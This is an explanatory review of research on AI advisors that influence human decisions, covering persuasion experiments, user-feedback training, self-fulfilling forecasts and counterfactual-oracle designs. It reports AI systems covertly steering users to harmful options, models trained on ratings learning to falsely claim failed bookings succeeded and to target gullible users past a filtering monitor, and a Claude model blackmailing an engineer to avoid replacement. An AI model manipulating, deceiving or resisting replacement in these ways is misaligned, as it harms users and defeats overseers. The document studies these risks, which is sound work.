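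The judge's starting belief is their only independent check on the reports. If it rises from 30 to 40 percent, they reach about 17 fewer correct verdicts in every 100. The same advisor that now recommends a supplier or a budget may well have told the director how often suppliers fail or how often extra computing is worthwhile. In that case, the advisor can influence both the starting belief and the evidence.

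A judge with limited attention will, in some cases, comply without thinking. This helps the prosecutor only if they can tell which cases those are. If they can't, they do best to keep to the original rule, because saying "guilty" every time would lose them all the cases in which the judge is paying attention. An AI advisor in a long conversation might be able to tell when the director isn't paying attention, for instance from how quickly the director approves things.

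Errors of reasoning can do just as much harm. A judge who ignores how common guilt is and looks only at the report will convict on a report of "guilty" even if every defendant gets one. Experiments can test how closely people follow Bayes' rule when they take advice.

Consulting several advisors is one way to restore an independent check. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing among AI models, each of which aims for good treatment but also favors one company's drugs. If every company has a model, the biases cancel out when averaged. They prove that competition can serve the user about as well as one perfectly aligned advisor when some weighted mix of the advisors' goals is close to the user's. A version of the result holds for users who make random errors in choosing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the idea to many users and finds that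 competition stops advisors from exploiting the privacy of their conversations with each user. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that every advisor on the market shares, such as a bias toward getting users to buy more computing.

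## How strongly people respond to AI advice and persuasion in experiments

Unlike the judge in the persuasion model, who reasons perfectly and knows how the prosecutor produces the evidence, people in experiments on AI persuasion usually do neither. They chat with an AI model for a few minutes, often about a subject they know little about, and researchers compare what they then think or do with a control group. Most of these experiments measure opinions, while the compliance rate is about actions, so results on opinions and results on actions need to be considered separately.

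### What makes an AI model persuasive

The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

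The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversation itself contributed a good deal to this. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that it had written. The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
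| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The small gain from personal information suggests that an advisor doesn't need to know much about its reader to be persuasive. But the information was mostly demographic details and a short statement of the participant's views. An AI advising a director might have years of emails and past decisions to draw on, and this experiment can't show how much that would help.

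The more persuasive models made more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But the models also became less accurate as they made more claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, by their estimate.

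Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the claims persuaded people. Telling one model to invent information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A developer who trained an advisor to be convincing could therefore unintentionally make it less truthful, without the falsehoods making it any more convincing.

Later models are also persuasive, but telling them to use facts doesn't make all of them more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments in August and November 2025, covering the US minimum wage and college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. It measured the share of people who took the AI's side, so its figures aren't directly comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

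On immigration, a conversation with an AI raised that share by 20 percentage points compared with a placebo, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. This comparison favors the AI, because a typical conversation lasted seven turns and took far more attention than the video. In the second experiment, the effects ranged from 12 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 19 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Instructions to use information raised Claude's effect from 17 to 20 points but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 to 11. Urging people to take a concrete step was associated with larger changes of opinion, but using many sources and numbers was not. However, the experiment didn't assign these tactics at random, so the models may have urged action when a person already seemed receptive.

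In an October 2026 experiment, described in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in three stages. The first used text from conspiracy websites, mainly to stop the model from refusing requests to persuade. The second used persuasive arguments, and the third used pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. They then had 835 people in the US read texts on ten political issues from one of the three versions of the model, GPT-4 or a neutral source.

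The second stage increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations over the first stage alone. The third added only 0.03, and GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. These results seem to conflict with the larger study, in which training a model to imitate persuasive conversations made no clear difference but choosing replies by their predicted effect did.

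Differences in data may explain some of the conflict between the two studies. Dalmiere and co-authors reused the same small collection of arguments for their last two stages, whereas the larger study's predictor was trained on 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion. The smaller study was also not preregistered, tested only static texts, and measured attitudes immediately after participants read them. Both studies found that extra training can make a small, freely available model more persuasive. In the larger study, it raised the same Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o.

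### AI models against skilled human persuaders

A shift of 9 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 paid participants recruited through the online platform Prolific. The AI models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first three experiments, people discussed UK policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

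The human persuaders were experienced debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | How many points better the AI did |
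|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of participants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

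Speed and length account for much of the AI's advantage. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A director who accepts only short memos would therefore remove most of this advantage, but the advisor could still argue about as well as a coached international debater, on any subject and at almost no cost.

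People in these conversations were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. The judge, by contrast, knows exactly how often a "guilty" report is false. But each partner was a stranger, so people couldn't rely on a persuader's reputation. An executive who had been misled by an advisor before might notice more.

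Most of the effect on opinion fades. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An advisor that people consult every week could renew the effect before it faded, though neither study tested repeated conversations on one issue. If a director is deciding whether to sign a permanent contract, the effect only has to last until the signing.

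### From opinions to actions

An advisor with a goal about the company's suppliers needs the director to sign something, so changing the director's opinion helps only if it leads to a signature. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. First, some talked for about seven minutes with an AI that urged them to sign, and others talked with one about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

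The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero across models and instructions. The researchers compared eight strategies in the second experiment. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Signing increased mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't.

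Given these results, the opinion studies are a weak guide to what an advisor could get people to do. The results also suggest that the director most at risk may be one who already leans toward the larger computing budget. An advisor could get that director to act without a new argument, just by offering practical help such as a draft email to the finance department.

People also give money when an AI asks them to. In the last of the contests with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation 21 pence above the control group's. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they found no lasting effect from either.

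The largest effect on a real choice comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book from a list in which one item in five, picked at random, was "sponsored". About 22 percent of people chose a sponsored book when the books appeared among ordinary search results, compared with 61 percent when a chatbot tried to persuade them. Participants could afterward keep the book or take a dollar instead, so the stakes were real but very small, and most people would have no strong feelings about the products.

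### Advisors with a hidden aim

People can be on guard against a chatbot that openly argues for a petition. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat covertness, or how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to change them, as one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. The director's advisor would be covert if it presented its budget proposal as neutral analysis.

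Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested covert influence. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful tracker, for instance, looked cheap but came with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI advisor for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

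All the advisors ran on GPT-4o, and only their instructions differed. The neutral advisor was told to serve the user. The manipulative advisor had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third advisor had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics.

In the purchasing decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 61 percent of cases with the manipulative advisor. With the neutral one, the rate was 28 percent according to the paper's main results and 36 percent according to its summary. In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42 percent with the manipulative advisor and 13 percent with the neutral one. When the model was given a hidden aim but no list of tactics, it came up with its own, and adding the list made no clear difference to how often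 people switched.

Few participants noticed the manipulation. In the purchasing decisions, 87 percent of those with the manipulative advisor called it helpful, and 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Suspicion was higher, at 29 percent, with the advisor that had the list of tactics, so heavier manipulation may be easier to notice.

The experiment probably overstates what such an advisor could do to a careful buyer. The products had no brand names, participants were deciding for an imaginary person, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. The neutral advisor used for comparison steered people toward the good option, so part of the gap is the benefit of good advice. Because the researchers supplied the hidden aim, the results show only that an advisor with such an aim would have the means to pursue it.

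Knowing an AI advisor's aim may help people resist its persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gives people some protection. In one experiment, the researchers also told some participants what the AI was trying to achieve, which brings them closer to the judge's position. Someone can give this kind of warning only if they know the advisor's aim, and the director's company might not know it.

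### Advice in everyday use

Outside experiments, people often come to an AI with a question, so it already has their attention. They seem quite willing to act on the answers. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized AI advice, describes work by Luettgau and co-authors in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also describes an experiment by Landes and co-authors in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. So people who follow advice can still be paying attention to the reasons for it, but an AI that argues as well as an elite debater will seldom give bad reasons.

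*Who's in Charge?* examines everyday use more broadly, analyzing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant from one week in December 2025. Two of its authors are at Anthropic. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or hand over personal decisions. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the ratings were within one step of a human's rating on a four-step scale.

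Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 76,000 a day if an assistant had 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

Some people asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent the text with few or no changes, and came back for the next message, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges. In 0.018 percent of all conversations, the researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. In 0.048 percent, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.

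These rates are probably too low, because the researchers could see only single conversations and would have missed anyone who took bad advice and never mentioned it again. The study also covers only one company's assistant and doesn't measure how often people follow ordinary advice. False beliefs mostly came from Claude agreeing with what users already thought, and users usually asked for the judgments and scripts they received, so the study isn't evidence of steering. It does show that some people will let an AI decide what they do, sentence by sentence, even though nobody designed the AI to bring this about.

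The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over that year. People may have come to rely on the assistant more, as in Oberman's model, or different people may have been leaving ratings. The data can't separate these two explanations.

### What the numbers imply for the compliance rate

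These results give rough values for the compliance rate, ε. If a share b of people would have taken the recommended action without advice, the share who take it with advice is ε + (1 − ε) × b. For the sponsored books, b is about 0.22 and the share with persuasion is 0.61, so ε is about 0.5.

The rise in petition signing equals ε × (1 − b), where ε is the compliance rate and b is the share of people who would sign without the advice. The compliance rate must therefore be at least as large as the rise, which means at least 0.13 in the first petition experiment and at least 0.20 in the second. In the supplier example, an advisor with a compliance rate of 0.2 would get about 14 percent of the gain from full compliance, and one with a rate of 0.5 would get about 40 percent.

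These figures are for particular messages, and an untested message might work better. But the decisions were minor. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the book was worth about a dollar to the people choosing. A company director about to sign a supply contract has lawyers and colleagues to consult and a reputation to protect, and might check the advice far more carefully. The merchants who overrode most of a decision tool's recommendations were making real business decisions.

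None of the experiments tested executives or senior officials in their own work. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, but this doesn't show that AI changes how anyone votes. Powerful people may be harder to persuade than paid survey participants because they have experts to consult. But they may also have less time to check each recommendation.

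An average compliance rate can also hide differences between people. A rate of 0.2 could mean that everyone follows one recommendation in five, or that one person in five follows every recommendation and the others follow none. The two groups would produce the same result over a single decision, but over ten independent decisions, an advisor would persuade 89 percent of the first group at least once and only 20 percent of the second. Researchers would have to advise the same people many times to tell the two patterns apart.

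The average response matters more for an advisor with many readers. If a million people had the conversation from the first petition experiment and responded as its participants did, about 128,000 more of them would sign. The researchers doubt that many people would sit through such a conversation without being paid. That is a serious obstacle for a political campaign but a smaller one for an assistant that people already use every day. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may still be unwilling to discuss nuclear disarmament.

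Carroll and colleagues point out that an advisor that can influence people with little effort will often have an incentive to do so. Even the lowest of these estimates is well above zero, and a seven-minute conversation takes an AI system very little effort.

The largest gap in the evidence is about how people come to rely on an advisor. The experiments measured how people responded to a conversation, and sometimes how long the effect lasted, but not whether it made them more likely to follow the next piece of advice. Measuring this would require giving people an advisor for months, assigning some of them a version that flatters or withholds explanations, and then comparing how often the groups follow the same new recommendation. Without such a study, we can't predict whether a director who follows one recommendation in five today will follow one in ten or nine in ten next year.

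## How an advisor comes to have a stake in what its readers do

In the experiment by Sabour and co-authors, the manipulative advisor steered people toward harmful products because the researchers had told it to. A company that buys an AI advisor would be unlikely to give it that instruction. The power-seeking theorems also assume an advisor that already prefers some outcomes and don't explain where the preference comes from. It could come from rewards that depend on people's reactions, from scoring predictions after people have read them, or from the human writing that developers train language models on.

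Evidence about each source might show two different things. Training can favor messages that influence people, so that the trained model sends them much as a person acts out of habit. Or the model can work out that influencing someone would serve an objective, and choose its messages for that reason. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues say that an *incentive* exists when a behavior raises a system's reward in training, whether or not the system ever learns the behavior, and that a system has *intent* if its behavior makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about an objective.

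Training can select for influence even if the model does no planning. Whether it plans matters to the director because a habit may appear only in situations like those in training, while an advisor that plans could find new ways to influence people when the old ones stop working.

### Selection without foresight

An early study, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), shows how selection can work on systems that never look ahead. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. Suppose a news service scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions, or by causing such a shift, changing who reads the news and what they like so that clicks become easier to predict.

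In one of the researchers' tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. They trained the agent to count only its current reward, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

They then added a second layer of training, in which many agents learned side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replaced the worst fifth. Agents trained this way often cooperated. An agent that cooperates in one round starts the next with an extra point, so it tends to score well when agents are selected for copying. Each agent still learned only from its present reward, but the copying favored agents that gave up points now for more later.

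The second layer had a similar effect in a simulated news service. Predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests moved faster and further from where they had started. Some change was inevitable because the researchers designed the simulation so that showing people an article always made them more interested in its topic, but they found that the copying increased the change.

A company could create such a second layer without meaning to. If it tried several versions of an advisor on different customers and kept the one with the best results after a quarter, it would favor versions that had made their customers easier to please. This could happen even if the company had trained each version only on single answers.

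### Training on users' approval

The most thorough experiment on rewards from people's reactions studied thumbs-up ratings, which AI companies can collect for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a second language model that played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They adjusted the model to make replies from the top group more likely and replies from the bottom group less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations.

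They did this separately in four situations:

| Situation | What led to high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge | Supporting the urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Say the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
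| A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| A user asks a political question | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well, except in some of its advice about trying harmful things. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Models from another family, Gemma 2, including one more than three times as large, learned similar behavior.

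The third situation comes closest to giving an advisor a stake in what its readers do. A user who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model gained by changing the user's decision, whereas in the therapy conversations it only had to approve of what the user already wanted. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead so reliably to better ratings.

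Having every therapy user reward bad advice is also unrealistic, so the researchers ran versions in which only some did. Notes in the conversation described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would therefore see mostly good advice.

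The model learned to identify gullible users without being told who they were. In one variation, half the users rewarded bad advice, and the notes about users differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned which color went with the users it could exploit, faster than when the notes described their character. In another variation, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by their replies. It gave harmful advice in 75 percent of conversations with users who rewarded such advice and 20 percent of conversations with users who didn't.

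One of the two main remedies the researchers tried was to mix in standard safety training, which made up as much as three quarters of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. When 2 percent of users rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original.

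The second remedy used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained switched to another kind of manipulation. It stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini missed many of these replies, even though it could see that the booking had failed and had been told that hiding errors was deceptive. In the therapy conversations, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the plainly harmful replies, but the model being trained still learned from the remaining borderline ones to give harmful advice.

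These results show selection for influence. To look for signs of planning, the researchers asked a model trained on the therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, often while proposing to manipulate them. In a rare case, it wrote that its motive was to keep "control and power" over the user's life. That suggests planning, though the model may have invented the motive because the researchers had told it to keep asking itself why it had each goal. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer.

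A better test would change the situation and see whether the model adapts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system is probably planning if it changes its behavior in ways that preserve or increase its influence over a person. The model trained to give advice about risky choices also lied about bookings, a task outside its training. This shows that learned behavior can spread to new tasks, but the model could have lied without working out what it stood to gain.

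The study had no real users, but Williams and colleagues point to work by Wen and co-authors, who tested people and found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince them that wrong answers are right. The model also gave only one or two replies in each conversation. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model behaved no worse than in the short ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show an advisor gradually building users' reliance to get better ratings later, as the advisor in Oberman's model does.

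### An advisor that can change its judge

Better ratings may not solve this problem. Even if the company asks the director to think carefully before rating each piece of advice, the advisor may change what the director thinks is good. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that there may then be no single correct reward to maximize.

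One extension of the ordinary decision process lets the reward depend on the person's current state of mind, including their beliefs, preferences and moods. For example, suppose an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one earns −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him a theory at every step earns a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. With three or more steps to go, the best policy is therefore to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

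The original Bob would say that the system should never have started, and the converted Bob would say that it should never stop, so no policy is best by both standards. If the numbers were the same but the system had introduced Bob to a difficult kind of music that he came to love, many people would side with the later Bob. A developer therefore can't decide from the mathematics alone which ratings to trust.

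Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose, and find problems with all of them. Using Bob's final opinion makes converting him worthwhile even in a single step. Using his initial opinion protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will work to keep him one. Another rule allows only policies that every possible version of Bob would like at least as much as having no system. This is safe, but in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

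Limiting the system to looking one step ahead removes the incentive to convert Bob but creates one to use clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later. A system that looks further ahead would avoid clickbait but might convert Bob. For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that adds up current ratings will change the person if it looks far enough ahead and the change raises the long-run average rating.

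The director's ratings could follow the same pattern as Bob's. A director who now objects to a larger computing budget might, after a year of working with one, rate every such recommendation highly. An advisor trained on the sum of those ratings has an incentive to cause that change, even if the director answers every survey honestly. This result is about which policy is best, but it doesn't show that any trained system has found that policy.

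### Forecasts that make themselves true

Developers could avoid ratings and reward an advisor only for accurate predictions, which seems to give it no stake in what happens. Statisticians have long used *proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability it believes. One such rule, squared error, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast, so lower scores are better.

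The guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. A prediction that affects what it predicts is called *performative*, a term that Perdomo and co-authors brought into machine learning in 2020.

Suppose that a widely read advisor publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail, and the bank's customers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10 percent worries only a few of them, and the bank then has a 10 percent chance of failing. A forecast of 99 percent starts a panic, and the bank then has a 99 percent chance of failing. Either forecast is correct once the advisor has published it, but their expected squared errors are very different:

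- 10 percent: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- 99 percent: 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

An advisor that chooses the forecast with the lower expected error will publish 99 percent, and the bank will almost certainly collapse. The score favors outcomes that are easy to predict, whether or not they are good for anyone. A forecast of 1 percent would score just as well if publishing it also made it accurate.

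The forecast may not even be honest. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for a similar bank, where announcing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent makes that the true chance of a run. Under squared error, however, the forecast with the lowest expected error is 100 percent, which makes the true chance 94.6 percent. Its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10 or 90 percent.

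A forecaster can gain from misreporting even when its influence is weaker and only one forecast is honest. Suppose the director's advisor predicts whether a small supplier will go bankrupt, and only a forecast of 30 percent would match the true chance once the director has acted on it. Each percentage point the advisor takes off that forecast lowers the true chance by half a point, because the director places more orders. If the advisor says 0 percent, the true chance is 15 percent. Its expected squared error is then 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast.

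Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence. Under fairly mild assumptions, an honest forecast that leaves any doubt about the outcome almost never has the best expected score. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can bring the best forecast as close to honesty as one likes. But if several forecasts would make themselves true, the rule still favors one of the two most extreme. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), which used an earlier model of yes-or-no forecasts, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events.

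Whether an actual advisor would learn this depends on its training. Records of past bank failures contain no cases in which the advisor's own forecast started a panic, so a system trained only on them may never learn to use its influence. Developers might also retrain it regularly on new results. If they treat the latest failure rate as given each time and adjust the forecast to match it, the forecast settles at a value that produces an equal failure rate. With the formula for the bank, an initial forecast below 60 percent ends up at 10 percent, and one above 60 percent ends up at 90 percent.

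This second forecaster could still cause a panic, but only because of where it started. Developers would bring back the stake in outcomes if they ran many forecasters, each with its own bank, and kept the most accurate ones. As with Krueger's agents, this selection would favor those whose forecasts had made events predictable.

Checking whether an advisor's probabilities come true can't show whether it has been steering events toward more predictable outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor's probabilities can match the outcomes it helps to cause even when its expected error is as high as possible. For example, if a forecast of 50 percent makes an event 50 percent likely, the forecast is exactly right, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest possible for a self-fulfilling forecast. All these results concern the incentives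 that scores create, and none demonstrates selection or planning in a deployed advisor.

### Goals copied from people

An advisor might also come to prefer some outcomes without being rewarded for influencing people. Developers begin training a language model by having it predict human writing, which includes sales pitches, love letters and begging emails. Carroll and colleagues note that models trained on internet text seem to learn manipulative behavior as well as ordinary persuasion. This behavior comes from the training data, and the developers' objective may have nothing to do with influence.

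*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that models could copy human goals as well as human behavior. People generally want to stay alive, and a system that copied that goal would try to keep itself running. An advisor with this goal would have a stake in whether the director renewed its contract. According to the paper, even ordinary human self-preservation would be dangerous in a system that had superhuman abilities and could run many copies of itself.

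Later training could add unintended goals, as it did for the agent in the CoinRun game. If good advice in an advisor's training was nearly always advice that people accepted, the goals "give good advice" and "get the advice accepted" would fit its behavior equally well. But an advisor with the second goal would be trying to control what its readers do.

One reply is that a text predictor need not have goals. A model can continue a con artist's letter by predicting what the con artist would write, without wanting the victim's money. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar point when they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world, including the people in it, without pursuing goals of its own. They still think today's chatbots may have such goals, because they believe training a system to imitate or please people can produce goals nobody chose.

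The reply seems correct about what prediction requires, but a person who receives a convincing imitation of a con artist's letter can still lose money. However, a goal that a model takes on as part of a role may last only as long as the conversation. A model that plays a pushy salesperson one day and a cautious accountant the next is unlikely to spend a year cultivating the director's trust. Copied goals are therefore a better reason to expect occasional manipulation than a long campaign for influence, unless later training makes one of the roles permanent.

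In at least one test, a model used messages to protect its own position. In 2025, Anthropic reported on a fictional scenario in which a Claude model worked as a company's assistant. It read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

This looks more like planning than anything in the studies by Krueger or Williams, because the model had to connect two facts and use one to change what a person would do about the other. However, Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Blackmail is also a common plot in fiction, so the model may have been continuing a familiar story. A model that was planning should also try to protect its position when no well-known story suggests how, but this scenario couldn't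 test that.

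## Designs meant to remove the incentive to influence readers

A cap on reliance limits how much influence an advisor can gain but does not remove its incentive to seek influence. Several researchers have tried to remove that incentive with designs in which the advisor gets no reward for changing what people do with its answers.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Suppose the director asks for the chance that a small supplier will go bankrupt within a year. The oracle writes an answer, and one of two things happens at random:

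- Usually, the software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows the director the answer.
- Occasionally, nobody ever sees the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure event*. An automated system stores the answer, waits a year, checks whether the supplier failed and scores the oracle.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's output, F is the quantity the question asks about, and S is a proper scoring rule, which favors honest forecasts. I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise.

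Now suppose the oracle could write a message that would frighten the director into dropping the supplier. If the director reads it, the oracle gets a score of zero whatever the director does next. If nobody reads it, the message can't influence the director, and the automated system scores it as an ordinary forecast. For the same reason, the oracle gains nothing by trying to persuade someone to release it.

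The oracle gets its best score by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the report. If the supplier has a 30 percent chance of failing when the director doesn't see the forecast, the oracle answers 30 percent, even if the director would react to that answer by cancelling orders and raising the chance to 60 percent. The oracle has no incentive to cause a bank panic by predicting one, because it is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads.

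Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 25 for the first company to 0 for the last. When the prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, so a company's profit became 70 percent of that baseline plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company with a baseline of 6 and a prediction of 6, the profit was 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

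The network learned only from the hidden rounds, and its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the public ones. Once the network predicts every baseline correctly, each public profit is 1.3 times the prediction, and by the formula the squared error averages about 19. The prediction for the company with a baseline of 6 would have to be 10.5 to come true in public, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. A network trained on public rounds could learn to predict 10.5 and thereby raise the company's profit to that level.

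The experiment shows what the reward favors. It doesn't test whether the design would restrain a system capable of manipulating people, because this network could only output a number.

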